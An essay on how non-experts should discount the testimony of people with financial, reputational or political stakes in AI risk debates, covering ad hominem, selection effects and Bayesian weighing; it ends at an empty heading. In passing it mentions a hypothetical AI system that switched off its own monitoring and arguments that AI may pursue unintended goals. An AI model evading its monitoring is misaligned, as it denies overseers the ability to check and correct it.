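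Bauer and colleagues found it noted in many papers that people with the least at stake in their careers, reputations and beliefs also tend to know the least. A novice who discounted everyone with a position to defend would be left with people who had never thought hard about AI. She would also repeat the Food and Drug Administration's mistake, because a company employee who had never published an opinion would seem less conflicted than a critic who had argued in public for ten years.

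### Praise, guilt and the careers of people who warn

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on the firm's website in 2023 that AI safety experts and AI ethicists are "paid to be doomers". Milder critics also say that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. The researchers' defenders reply that hardly anyone would choose the work to get rich, and that those with technical skills could earn more at an AI company.

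The reply works well against the claim that money drew a machine learning engineer to the work. It is less convincing for a writer or campaigner whose only reputation is for warning people, and it does not address standing. *Beyond Money*, an essay about doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, suggests that moral convictions may be a stronger source of conflict than money, partly because they win recognition from people who share them. The same could be true of a safety researcher who turned down a larger salary. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she is sincere, but it also suggests that she would find the belief hard to give up.

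Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute relies on donors who fear AI, has described a gift of cryptocurrency that was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He says he has already changed his institute's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been paying for an attempt to build advanced AI quickly, that making such a system safe might need separate work. In the early 2020s he decided that technical work would not succeed in time and turned mostly to warning the public. He kept his job both times, which is evidence that he can change his mind without losing his funding. But both changes were towards greater alarm, and his donors might not keep funding him if he became less worried.

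Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience, thinks attention can shape people's views on AI risk even without a salary. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he writes that he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive praise, and grow more alarmist over time. He argues that after a few steps, some keep going because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

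Ng gives no names or numbers, so a reader can't tell how often this happens. Some of the people he has in mind may have become more worried because AI systems became more capable. It would help to know whether their warnings grew stronger after praise or after the release of a new system. Praise could also make a sceptic less willing to change their mind. Someone might post a mild doubt about one chatbot, gain thousands of followers and then find it hard to admit that the next chatbot is much better. Ng thinks any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies. He declares his loyalty to the AI community and to open-source software, but doesn't mention that he runs a fund that starts AI companies.

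Employees of AI companies have their self-respect at stake. Andreessen explains their warnings with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A researcher who says that her work could end the world is also claiming that it is among the most important work anyone has done. But she also has a motive to believe the danger is small, because otherwise she has to explain to herself why she is helping to create it. Outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger, and the answer probably differs among employees.

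### Rivals for attention

Many academic critics work in AI ethics, which studies harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Some of them have built their reputations on arguing that AI is overrated, and each new system that does what they said AI could not do makes that position harder to defend. They also see AI safety researchers as competitors for attention and money. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected the two groups to accuse each other equally. Häggström is a mathematician who says his heart is on the safety side, so he is not a neutral observer.

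Häggström cites some evidence on whether AI safety crowds out AI ethics. One study found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose for the rest of 2023 after that spring's extinction warnings. In an experiment, people who had first been exposed to AI safety concerns gave more support to dealing with present harms. Häggström thinks neither result is conclusive. Even if both are right, the critics would still have a stake, because a critic who wrongly believes she is losing grants because of talk of extinction has as much reason to dismiss it as one who is right.

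Häggström also looks for psychological reasons why critics reject the danger. He suspects that years of joking about the Terminator films have persuaded some of them that the subject is silly. Others, he thinks, see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger that would kill everyone is hard to fit into that picture. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. He turned to psychology because he finds the critics' arguments weak, a judgement that a novice cannot check.

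Rivalry can affect how people quote each other. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat than biased ones, but added that bias already exists and is urgent too. Häggström says that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres left out the second part when they quoted him. The shorter version makes Hinton sound indifferent to the harms that Gebru studies.

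### Movements, parties and nations

Some critics have a political programme that would be harder to pursue if people took the extinction warnings at face value. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute calls for fighting "tech oligarchy" and rejecting the industry's present course whether or not the technology works well, which makes its programme less dependent on any claim about what AI can do. But the institute also treats artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any mental task, as a mythology that serves the companies. An employee who came to think such a system was close would probably have to disagree with the institute in public.

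Andreessen is just as committed to the opposite view. In his 2023 essay he called the development of AI a moral obligation to our children. His manifesto that October named "existential risk", along with "sustainability", as part of a campaign against technology and life. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped at the lives AI could save. To accept that AI might be catastrophic, he would have to write down some investments and also admit that there was truth in an idea he had listed among his enemies.

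A founder of Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate all work, has argued that money influences beliefs about AI much less than friends and colleagues do. He gives the example of billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. The example only partly supports him, because a billionaire's single vote hardly affects her tax bill, while a founder's argument can bring in investors and staff. But if he is right about friends and colleagues, a list of people's shareholdings leaves out the stronger influence on their beliefs.

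Loyalty to a country or party can have a similar effect. An American who thinks the United States must build the most powerful AI before China does has a reason to doubt warnings that would slow the country down. According to Häggström, Torres sees superintelligence as a Western and colonial project, and someone who holds that view has a reason to oppose it even if it is safe. Party loyalty already affects how Americans respond to the warnings. Marshall saw left-leaning readers reject Coxon's warnings as industry propaganda, while the Bull Moose Project presents AI safety as a cause paid for by Democratic donors. A Republican who shares Coxon's fears may therefore find it easier to keep quiet.

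### Who joins, who speaks and who changes

Nearly everyone at a safety nonprofit may think the risk is high even if their jobs didn't persuade them, because people choose where to work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people trained in machine learning think a catastrophe is likely, and 30 percent of those 200 join safety nonprofits, compared with 2 percent of the other 800. The nonprofits then employ 60 worried people and 16 unworried ones. Worried people make up 79 percent of the staff, compared with 20 percent of the original group, although nobody has changed their mind.

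AI companies attract people who think the risk is low or manageable, and some employees who stop believing this leave. When a worried employee such as Coxon resigns, the remaining staff are slightly less worried on average. Agreement within a camp is therefore almost as likely when pay does not distort opinions as when it does, so it is weak evidence of distortion.

The research group AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, describes this kind of sorting in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, using old predictions of when AI would match human abilities. The median researcher working on general AI expected this about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. People who expect success soon are more likely to join such a field, which could explain the whole gap. But AI Impacts acknowledges that the specialists may simply have known more, and that wishful thinking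 or self-serving bias could also have contributed. Häggström reports that by 2024, estimates in and around the leading companies had often fallen from decades to less than ten years. If these estimates prove right, the enthusiasts who joined early were closer to the truth than their more cautious colleagues.

People who speak publicly about AI are also a selected group. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so readers will never learn that the others expect it later. A poll can reach people who have nothing dramatic to announce. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Kaj Sotala points to a 1973 poll of 63 experts in or around AI, 26 of whom thought adult-level AI would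 take more than 50 years. He suspected that experts who volunteer predictions differ from those who are surveyed, but said he had no real data to confirm it.

If people join a camp because they already share its views, a novice has reason to give less weight to how many of them agree. But that is no reason to think any one of them reasons badly, since they may have joined because they had understood something. She would have reason to doubt each of them if pay or praise had changed their opinions.

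To tell whether people brought their opinions about AI risk to a job or formed them there, researchers would need to know what the same people thought at different times. Suppose a survey asks recruits to a safety nonprofit about the risk on their first day and again three years later. If 80 percent think it high both times, they probably brought the opinion with them. If the share rises from 50 to 80 percent, the cause could be the salary, new friends or what they learned at work. Applicants whom the nonprofit narrowly rejected would make a useful comparison, since they probably started with similar opinions and saw the same news. But they would have missed both the pay and the training, so the comparison could not separate the effect of incentives from that of learning.

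A better test would be a case where people's stakes change while their jobs stay the same. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may be one, because it made employees with many shares far richer than colleagues who do similar work but hold few. If the two groups' opinions about the risk diverged after that date, a difference in knowledge would be unlikely to explain it. Researchers would have to compare changes in opinion, since employees who joined early hold more shares and may have had different opinions before the listing.

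Dated statements can help show whether a speaker held an opinion before he had a stake in it. The Mechanize founder says he expressed doubts about AI risk in hundreds of posts, messages and conversations from at least 2023 onward, before he had any plan to start the company. That is good evidence that starting the company did not cause his doubts, but it also means he has hundreds of statements to take back if he turns out to be wrong.

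## When a motive is a reason to doubt and when it is an ad hominem

A speaker's stake can mislead novices only where they rely on the speaker's word. Suppose a metallurgist paid by a ladder manufacturer testifies about a broken rail. When she points to the drill holes in it, jurors can see them for themselves, whatever her fee. When she adds that holes of that size would make a rail snap, most jurors have to take her word for it, and they won't notice if the fee has made her careless or dishonest. They therefore have good reason to give that statement less weight than they would if it came from an engineer with nothing to gain.

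Jurors who believe the metallurgist on her word are relying on testimony, while jurors who believe her for reasons they can examine themselves are relying on an argument. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points out that someone who has evidence for a claim apart from an expert's word can go straight to that evidence. The expert's motives then no longer matter.

Most public statements about AI risk mix testimony and argument. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers admit fears in private that they play down in the press. Outsiders did not hear those conversations, so his shares, his friends and his reasons for leaving all bear on whether to believe him. A commentator for The Daily Wire, a conservative media company, thinks Anthropic staged the episode. But he also disputes part of the danger, arguing that AI agents that can break into a website still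 can't reach a nuclear plant because most critical infrastructure in America has no physical connection to the internet. Readers can check whether the infrastructure is connected, whatever they think of his politics.

Mizrahi draws the more radical conclusion that nobody has justified treating an expert's judgement as evidence. He cites experiments in which judges, doctors, philosophers and programmers showed the same biases as laypeople. If he were right, a novice could ignore experts' motives, because the word of an expert with no stake would be worthless too. But a doctor whose choice of treatment depends partly on how the options are described can still know far more than her patients about which treatments work. Mizrahi's earlier argument, that experts often do no better than novices when they judge under uncertainty, is more troubling. It applies much more to forecasts of extinction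 than to a researcher's report of what a system did in a test.

### Kinds of personal attack

An ad hominem tries to defeat a claim or argument by pointing to a fact about the person who makes it. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the kinds that logic textbooks usually condemn, though he denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. An abusive attack points to a fault of character or intellect. Weiss-Blatt's description of Yudkowsky as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction comes close to this. A circumstantial attack attributes someone's position to self-interest or dogma, and a tu quoque ("you too") answers a criticism by pointing out that the critic has done the same thing.

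The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton defined the categories differently. He used "circumstantial" for the charge that a person's situation or conduct clashes with what they say, and "bias" for the separate charge that they have something to gain. Anthropic's critics make both charges. Some make the circumstantial one by asking why the company builds a technology that its own researchers think could kill everyone. Others make the bias one by saying that it talks about danger to raise its value. Marks answered the circumstantial charge when he said that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals, but his answer does not show that the warnings are free of a sales motive.

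*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) examines attacks that use a person's situation to disqualify them from taking a view or making a criticism. Telling Coxon that he has no business criticising OpenAI while he holds its shares is such an attack. The shares may affect how much to trust his account of the company, but they don't make his criticism improper.

According to Scientific American, Walton held that an ad hominem is valid when the facts about the person are relevant to the conclusion. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, also argues that some ad hominems are legitimate. The metallurgist's fee is relevant to how far jurors should trust her opinion about the rail's strength, but not to whether the rail has holes in it. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial attack as a defeasible argument, one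 that stands until someone gives a good reason against it. Listeners test it with critical questions. The most useful for a novice would be whether the speaker really has the stake and whether the novice is relying on the speaker's word at all.

Poisoning the well is harder to defend. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyses it as a tactic for silencing an opponent, which violates her right to argue about a subject that both sides had agreed to discuss. Suppose an accelerationist tells an audience that everyone who fears extinction is paid to fear it. A safety researcher who then replies has already lost, because the audience will hear her reply as more of what she is paid to say. Coxon had the same trouble when he denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, since a marketer would deny it too. A listener who can't think of anything the speaker could say in her own favour is ignoring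 her, which goes further than discounting what she says.

### Explaining a mistake before finding one

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his mother tell his father, who was defending a theorem about triangles, that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis insisted that people should show that a belief is false before they explain why anyone holds it. If a man calculates that he has a large bank balance, others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his sums, not by studying his character.

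Bulverism often relies on the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, a guide from Lander University, covers both fallacious and nonfallacious uses of such reasoning. Suppose a man thinks a bridge is safe only because the builder told him so, and then learns that the builder never inspected it. He has lost his reason for thinking the bridge safe, but he has not learned that it is dangerous. Similarly, if the public came to fear AI because of a well-funded campaign, as Sacks claims, people may have poor reasons for their fear, but the danger could still be real.

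The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a more respectable-looking relative of Bulverism, which he calls the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy. A person reasons that her own view is correct, so anyone who disagrees is mistaken. She thinks her opponent is as clever and well informed as she is and hasn't just made a slip, so she concludes that he must be biased. Ballantyne objects that she could use this reasoning against anybody, including people who know far more than she does, and would never have to change her mind.

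### Arguments that a novice can only half follow

Lewis's advice assumes that the doubter can get the accounts and add them up. Someone who can't knows only that a man she considers hopeful says he is rich. That gives her some reason to believe him less than she would believe a gloomier man. As long as she doesn't conclude from this that he is poor, she isn't making the mistake Lewis describes.

The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly opens his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) with a similar case, which Princeton Alumni Weekly reprinted. Plato held that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. Readers suspect him of bias even though he gave a complicated argument for this, and their suspicion is fair. In a long argument, a writer's wishes can affect which examples he chooses and which objections he answers, and readers who find each step plausible may miss what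 he left out. Their suspicion is a reason to look harder at the argument, but they still have to find the fault in it.

AI risk arguments put novices in this position all the time. Suppose a laboratory runs twenty safety tests on a system, which passes fifteen and fails five. The company publishes three of the passes and a campaign group publishes three of the failures. A reader could check all six reports and find them accurate. Three tests drawn at random would all be passes about 40 percent of the time and all be failures less than 1 percent of the time. Three failures would therefore be alarming if the tests had been drawn at random, but when a group went looking for failures, they show little more than that the system failed at least three tests.

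The motive here is a reason to wonder which results the reader was not shown. Ballantyne makes a similar point about juries: a lawyer looks for experts who will support her side, so a wise juror may discount their testimony without thinking that any of them is biased. An omission can mislead even when every word is accurate, as in the shortened Hinton quotation that Häggström complained of. A novice can often find such an omission by looking up the original or reading what the speaker's opponents quote, but she will find it much harder to discover a test that a company ran and never mentioned.

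### Yudkowsky and Soares on executives' motives

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that AI leaders spread fear to gain status and investment. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they argue that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave, and that the danger is equally real whether or not talking about it is profitable. Executives' motives can show "a little" about how far to trust them, but hardly anything about the technology. They therefore beg readers to engage with the book's arguments, which are that AI will have drives of its own, that it will probably pursue ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligence would have the means to kill everyone.

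They are right that a speaker's motives don't settle whether AI is safe, and their advice is close to Lewis's advice about the bank balance. A reader who concludes that AI is safe because executives profit from calling it dangerous has committed the genetic fallacy. But they also recommend asking whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after surpassing human intelligence, and a novice can't answer that directly. She may follow the reasoning that a system trained for one purpose could end up pursuing another, but to judge how likely this is, she has to trust somebody about what training does to real systems and whether the book's examples are typical. The "little" that motives reveal about a speaker can then be a large share of her evidence.

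Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on testimony. They mention a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers, and stress that many people who express concern have no corporate incentives. They say they warned against the race with "zero corporate incentives" years before the companies existed. If a warning is more credible when the person giving it has no financial motive, it must be less credible when that person has one. The word "corporate" also leaves out other stakes that people who warn can have, such as a reputation or the support of donors.

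They do offer one piece of evidence that a novice can check by comparing two texts. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left this out and listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation. The contrast is a good reason to be careful about trusting what Altman says on the subject, but it doesn't show which statement was closer to what he believed.

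### Five accusations

Andreessen wrote that some people are "paid to be doomers" and advised readers to treat their statements accordingly. This is reasonable advice when readers are relying on someone's word. If a researcher's salary depends on grants for reducing AI risk, her word that the risk is grave deserves less weight than that of someone equally knowledgeable without such a salary. The same advice applies to an investor who says that AI will save the world. It would be a fallacy, though, to use it as a reason to skip the researcher's published arguments.

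Kwon's suspicion about who was funding OpenAI's critics is a mixed case. If a group presents itself as independent, the public has a fair interest in knowing whether Musk pays it. But a legal brief, such as the one Encode filed in support of Musk, consists mostly of arguments that a judge can examine, and they would be no weaker if Musk had paid for them. His funding would still be a reason to give somewhat less weight to any factual claims in the brief that the court can't verify.

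The Daily Wire's commentator questions motives both fairly and unfairly in the same article. He asks how much equity Coxon holds in the companies he criticised, which is a sensible question about a witness. He also writes that Coxon and the television host Anderson Cooper left out the separation between infrastructure and the internet because they "want to stoke as much fear as possible". This is Bulverism, because he offers no evidence against the possibility that they didn't know about the separation or doubted that it would stop an advanced AI. But he avoids the genetic fallacy, because he concludes that people should take the concerns seriously even if they were raised for bad reasons.

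The AI Now Institute treats artificial general intelligence as a mythology that serves AI companies. The idea does serve them, but it would do so whether such systems were five years away or impossible. A reader who takes its usefulness to the companies as a sign that it is false commits the genetic fallacy. To argue that it is false, she would need evidence about the technology, which other critics, such as LeCun, claim to have.

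On the safety side, Häggström's guess about how Terminator jokes affect critics follows Lewis's order, since Häggström had already judged the critics' arguments weak on other grounds. The guess still gives a novice no reason to reject the critics, because if he was wrong about their arguments, there is no mistake to explain.

### Bias as it looks from each side

People are poor judges of whether they are applying the same standard to everyone. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues found that people tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which is known as the bias blind spot. Ballantyne reviews the research on its causes. People judge others' bias by what they do, but judge their own by looking inward. Biased thinking feels like any other thinking, so they don't notice it. They also assume that they see the world more or less as it is, so they conclude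 that a well-informed person who disagrees must be distorting it. And they like to think well of themselves. In one experiment Pronin and a colleague let observers read or hear what other participants had been thinking, and the observers still attributed more bias to those participants than to themselves.

Kelly's account explains why opponents so often accuse each other of bias. He defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, so anyone who calls a source biased needs a view about what the correct answer is. If a newspaper regularly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2 percent, a reader who thinks the chance is 20 percent will see it consistently err towards reassurance, while a reader who thinks it is one in ten thousand will see it consistently err towards alarm. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024), Kelly uses the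 same account to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that only a biased person would make the accusation.

Even a novice with no settled view probably has a leaning, and it affects whose stakes she notices. The reviewer of Kelly's book for Public Discourse (2023), who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague who wondered how he could teach the subject fairly. When he asked whether a professor who supported abortion rights would have the same difficulty, she said, "But that's different." Similarly, a novice who discounts LeCun because his start-up depends on today's language models reaching a dead end should also discount a safety researcher whose institute would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small.

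Treating people evenly means asking the same questions about each of them, though the answers may differ. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a father thinks his son played best at a school music contest. Listeners can fairly discount his opinion, but they no longer have the same reason to if he is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls such training an enlightening factor and suspects that people seldom look for one in their opponents. In the AI dispute, an enlightening factor might be a researcher's habit of letting a hostile colleague check her results before publication.

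In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Scott Alexander warns that people can invent a bias for any position. Calling opponents of moon colonies "Luddites" may only restate their opinion as if it were the cause. "Doomer" and "techno-optimist" are often used the same way. Alexander would allow a charge of bias if it is surprising, can be quantified, or points to a less biased alternative. For example, it is fair to mention that a drug's maker ran the study supporting the drug, because the listener may not have known and can look for a study by someone else. By the same standard, the size of Anthropic's shareholdings is worth mentioning, but a general remark about Silicon Valley's love of technology is not.

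### Suspending judgement or believing everyone a little less

Ballantyne concludes that people should hold many controversial beliefs with less confidence, because they can seldom show that their opponents are more biased than they are. This is milder than believing nobody, which a novice might decide to do if every speaker has a stake and no listener is a reliable judge of bias. He wonders only at the end whether abstaining from judgement might be the best course in some controversies.

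Kelly is less sympathetic to this kind of doubt. He thinks an unbiased person can generally resist it better than a biased person can. *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024) explains that, on his view, she may even rely on her lack of bias to conclude that her opponent is biased. The reviewer of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees. He imagines a man who has a reliable inner compass but doesn't know it. The man points north every time he is blindfolded and spun around, but the reviewer thinks his belief is no more rational than a correct guess. Even if Kelly is right, his answer helps the unbiased expert but not the novice, who would need to know which expert is unbiased.

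A novice should suspend judgement entirely only if the speakers' words give her no information, and having a stake rarely makes someone's words uninformative. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent might have moved her further if he had worked for a company that gained nothing from alarm, but it can still move her somewhat. The less likely he would have been to give that estimate if the risk were small, the more it should move her. She also has no reason to discount arguments and documents that she can check, whoever produced them. Suspending judgement makes most sense for a claim that rests wholly on the word of people she has equally strong reasons to doubt. Even then, she can suspend judgement about that claim and still reasonably believe the same people when they describe what a system did in a published test that others have repeated.

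## How far an interested expert's word should move you

A novice who decides to believe an interested expert less must also decide how much less. She can work this out with Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, if she can roughly estimate two things about the expert.

The rule is simplest in odds. Someone who thinks a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real thinks it four times likelier to be unreal, so her odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. When an expert warns her, she multiplies:

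odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

To update on an expert's warning, a reader multiplies her prior odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which Goldman used to weigh agreement among experts. This ratio is the probability that the expert would warn if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would warn if it were not. Her new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

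A likelihood ratio of 4 means that the expert is four times as likely to warn about a real danger as about an imaginary one. A ratio of 1 means that he warns just as often either way, so his warning should not change your estimate of the danger at all. This is true even of an expert who warns about 95 percent of real dangers, if he also warns about 95 percent of imaginary ones.

### A disinterested expert and a paid one

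Suppose an expert with nothing at stake warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 4, so it raises the novice's odds from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50 percent. If he instead tells her there is no danger, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and her odds fall to 0.0625, a probability of about 6 percent.

Now suppose the expert works for a group that raises money to fight this danger. He warns her with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of his warning is about 1.6, which raises her belief only to 28 percent. If he reassures her instead, the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.4, or one eighth, and her belief drops to about 3 percent.

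Counting cases gives the same answers. Of 1,000 alleged dangers, 200 are real. The paid expert warns of 190 of those and 480 of the other 800, so 190 of his 670 warnings (28 percent) are right. He gives 330 reassurances, and only 10 of them are wrong.

| Expert | Chance he warns if the danger is real | Chance he warns if it is not | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
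| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Paid to warn | 0.95 | 0.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Fully captured | 1 | 1 | 20% | He never gives one |

The paid expert's warning raises the novice's estimate of the risk much less than the disinterested expert's does, but it still raises it. Even a warning from a fully captured expert, who would warn whatever the facts, leaves her at the 20 percent she started with.

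People are most likely to go from "he is paid to say it" to "it is false" when they learn about the payment late. The novice hears the warning, raises her belief in the danger from 20 to 50 percent, and then finds out who employs the expert. Her belief should fall to 28 percent, which is still higher than before the warning, even though a drop of 22 points can feel like evidence that the danger is imaginary. The payment could push her below 20 percent only if the expert were more likely to warn when the danger was unreal than when it was real. A habitual liar might behave like that, but someone paid to warn has no reason to keep quiet about real dangers.

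### Reassurance from someone paid to warn

The paid expert's reassurance is testimony against interest, a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests. It lowered the novice's estimate to 3 percent, compared with 6 percent after the disinterested expert's reassurance, but this difference depends on how the payment affects the paid expert.

When the danger is real, the disinterested expert wrongly reassures people 20 times in 100 and the paid expert 5 times, so payment removes three quarters of the mistaken reassurances. When there is no danger, the disinterested expert reassures people 80 times in 100 and the paid expert 40 times, so payment removes only half of the correct reassurances. This is plausible if the evidence against a real danger is usually patchy and easy to explain away, while the evidence against an imaginary danger is usually solid.

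If the payment had removed three quarters of his reassurances in both cases, the paid expert would reassure people 5 times in 100 when the danger was real and 20 times in 100 when it was not. The ratio would be a quarter, the same as for the disinterested expert. A statement against interest therefore deserves extra weight only if strong evidence overcomes the speaker's interest more often than weak evidence does. The statement must also really be against his interest, which is harder to establish when he wins new admirers by breaking with his own side.

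### When the novice does not know how biased the speaker is

A novice rarely knows which row of the table an expert belongs in. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be disinterested or fully captured. She should average the two probabilities of a warning, which gives 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises her probability that the danger is real to 27 percent. Averaging the two ratios, 4 and 1, would give 2.5 and raise it to 38 percent. That is too high because captured experts give more warnings, so hearing a warning should also raise her probability that he is captured, from 50 to 76 percent. If he reassures her instead, she knows that he isn't captured, and her probability of danger can fall to 6 percent.

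The novice may not know which way a stake biases an expert, as with shares in an AI company. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the expert is the one paid to warn or his mirror image, paid to reassure. His warning would take her to 34 percent and his reassurance to 11 percent, compared with 50 and 6 for the disinterested expert. Her uncertainty about the direction of the stake weakens both statements, and neither clearly counts as testimony against interest.

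The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out a general treatment of sources whose reliability is in doubt. They had scientific instruments in mind, but the mathematics also fits speakers. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability, called *a*, whatever the truth. If the source reports directly on the hypothesis and has a probability *r* of being reliable, the likelihood ratio of a positive report is:

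[r + (1 − r) × a] ÷ [(1 − r) × a]

A speaker's interest affects *a*, the chance that he would give the warning if he were unreliable. Suppose the novice thinks the warning has a 20 percent chance of being true and gives each of two speakers an even chance of being reliable. The first speaker, if unreliable, would warn nine times in ten, as someone paid to warn might. His warning alone would raise her confidence in the claim to 35 percent and lower her trust in him to 18 percent. The second, if unreliable, would warn only one time in ten, perhaps because he has money in the technology. His warning alone would raise her confidence in the claim to 73 percent and her trust in him to 67 percent.

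Repetition makes the difference larger. If the first speaker warns again, the listener's estimate rises from 35 to 36 percent, but if the second does, it reaches 96 percent. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report from a doubtful source can even add more support than one from a new, independent source, provided that the doubtful source would rarely give positive reports by chance.

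They also found that a second positive report from the same source can lower confidence in a hypothesis when it concerns a different sign that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a commentator has a 40 percent chance of being reliable, and if he is unreliable, he claims to see any given sign of danger 90 percent of the time. Each sign has a 40 percent chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 5 percent chance if it is not. When he reports one sign, the novice's confidence that the danger is real rises from 20 to 24 percent. When he reports a second, unrelated sign, her confidence falls to 22 percent, because she now suspects that he would find signs of danger anywhere.

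The model treats unreliable sources as randomizers, which Claveau objects to in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. This assumption suits faulty thermometers better than interested people. Most paid experts respond to the facts to some extent, as the one in the table does. A person who warned on Monday is also likely to warn on Tuesday to stay consistent, so 96 percent after two warnings is too high.

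The model does better as a description of how people adjust their trust. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for it in an experiment, and Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people revise their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim is. The same warning can therefore lower one listener's trust in a speaker and raise another's. Suppose a speaker has an even chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, warns half the time. After one warning, a listener who had thought the danger 20 percent likely should lower her trust in him to 29 percent, while a listener who had thought it 80 percent likely should raise his to 62 percent. Both should now think the danger more likely, at 43 and 92 percent. But if the first listener then cites her low opinion of the speaker as a separate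 reason to dismiss the warning, she is counting her original doubt twice.

### Choosing among true facts

Bayes's rule also shows how much to discount a true fact that a speaker has picked out. Suppose that a safety test fails 30 percent of the time if a system is dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it is safe. A novice who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is dangerous, and then sees one randomly chosen test fail, should raise her estimate to 60 percent. But suppose a campaigner looks through ten such tests and reports a failure whenever he finds one. He will find at least one 97 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 40 percent of the time if it is safe, so his report should raise her estimate only to 38 percent. If he had fifty tests to look through, he would almost always find a failure, and his report should raise it only to 21 percent. To weigh his report,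 she needs to know how many tests he could choose from.

She can also learn from what a motivated speaker leaves out. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 students a fictional application from James, who wanted to study mathematics at university. The students rated whether the university should accept him before and after reading a reference. One reference mentioned only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. It lowered their ratings when it came from his mathematics teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised his ratings slightly.

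The teacher knows how good James is, wants to help him and is unwilling to lie, so he would have mentioned a talent for mathematics if James had one. The experimenters treat silence as a third possible report, alongside "yes" and "no", and it counts against James if it is more probable when he lacks the talent than when he has it. They checked this against the students' own estimates. Among students who read only the weak reference, four gave estimates under which silence should not have counted against James, and none of the four lowered their rating. The model's overall predictions matched individual ratings only moderately (correlation 0.43).

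When an expert reports selectively, the fact that he is paid to make a claim can be a good reason to think it is probably false. Suppose a campaigner is paid to warn about a danger from AI, knows a laboratory's results well, and always publishes the worst thing he can find. If the danger is real, he has a 0.8 chance of finding something serious, such as a system that switched off its own monitoring. If it is not, the chance is 0.1. When he finds nothing serious, he complains about a trivial fault. A novice who hears only that complaint can infer that he found nothing serious, because he would have published it. She should therefore multiply her odds that the danger is real by 0.2/0.9, which lowers her belief from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

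An expert's failure to mention something worse is evidence of safety only if he would have known about it and could have said so. An employee whose contract forbids him to describe unpublished tests might offer only vague remarks whether or not the danger was real, so his vagueness is no evidence of safety.

### Experiments on personal attacks

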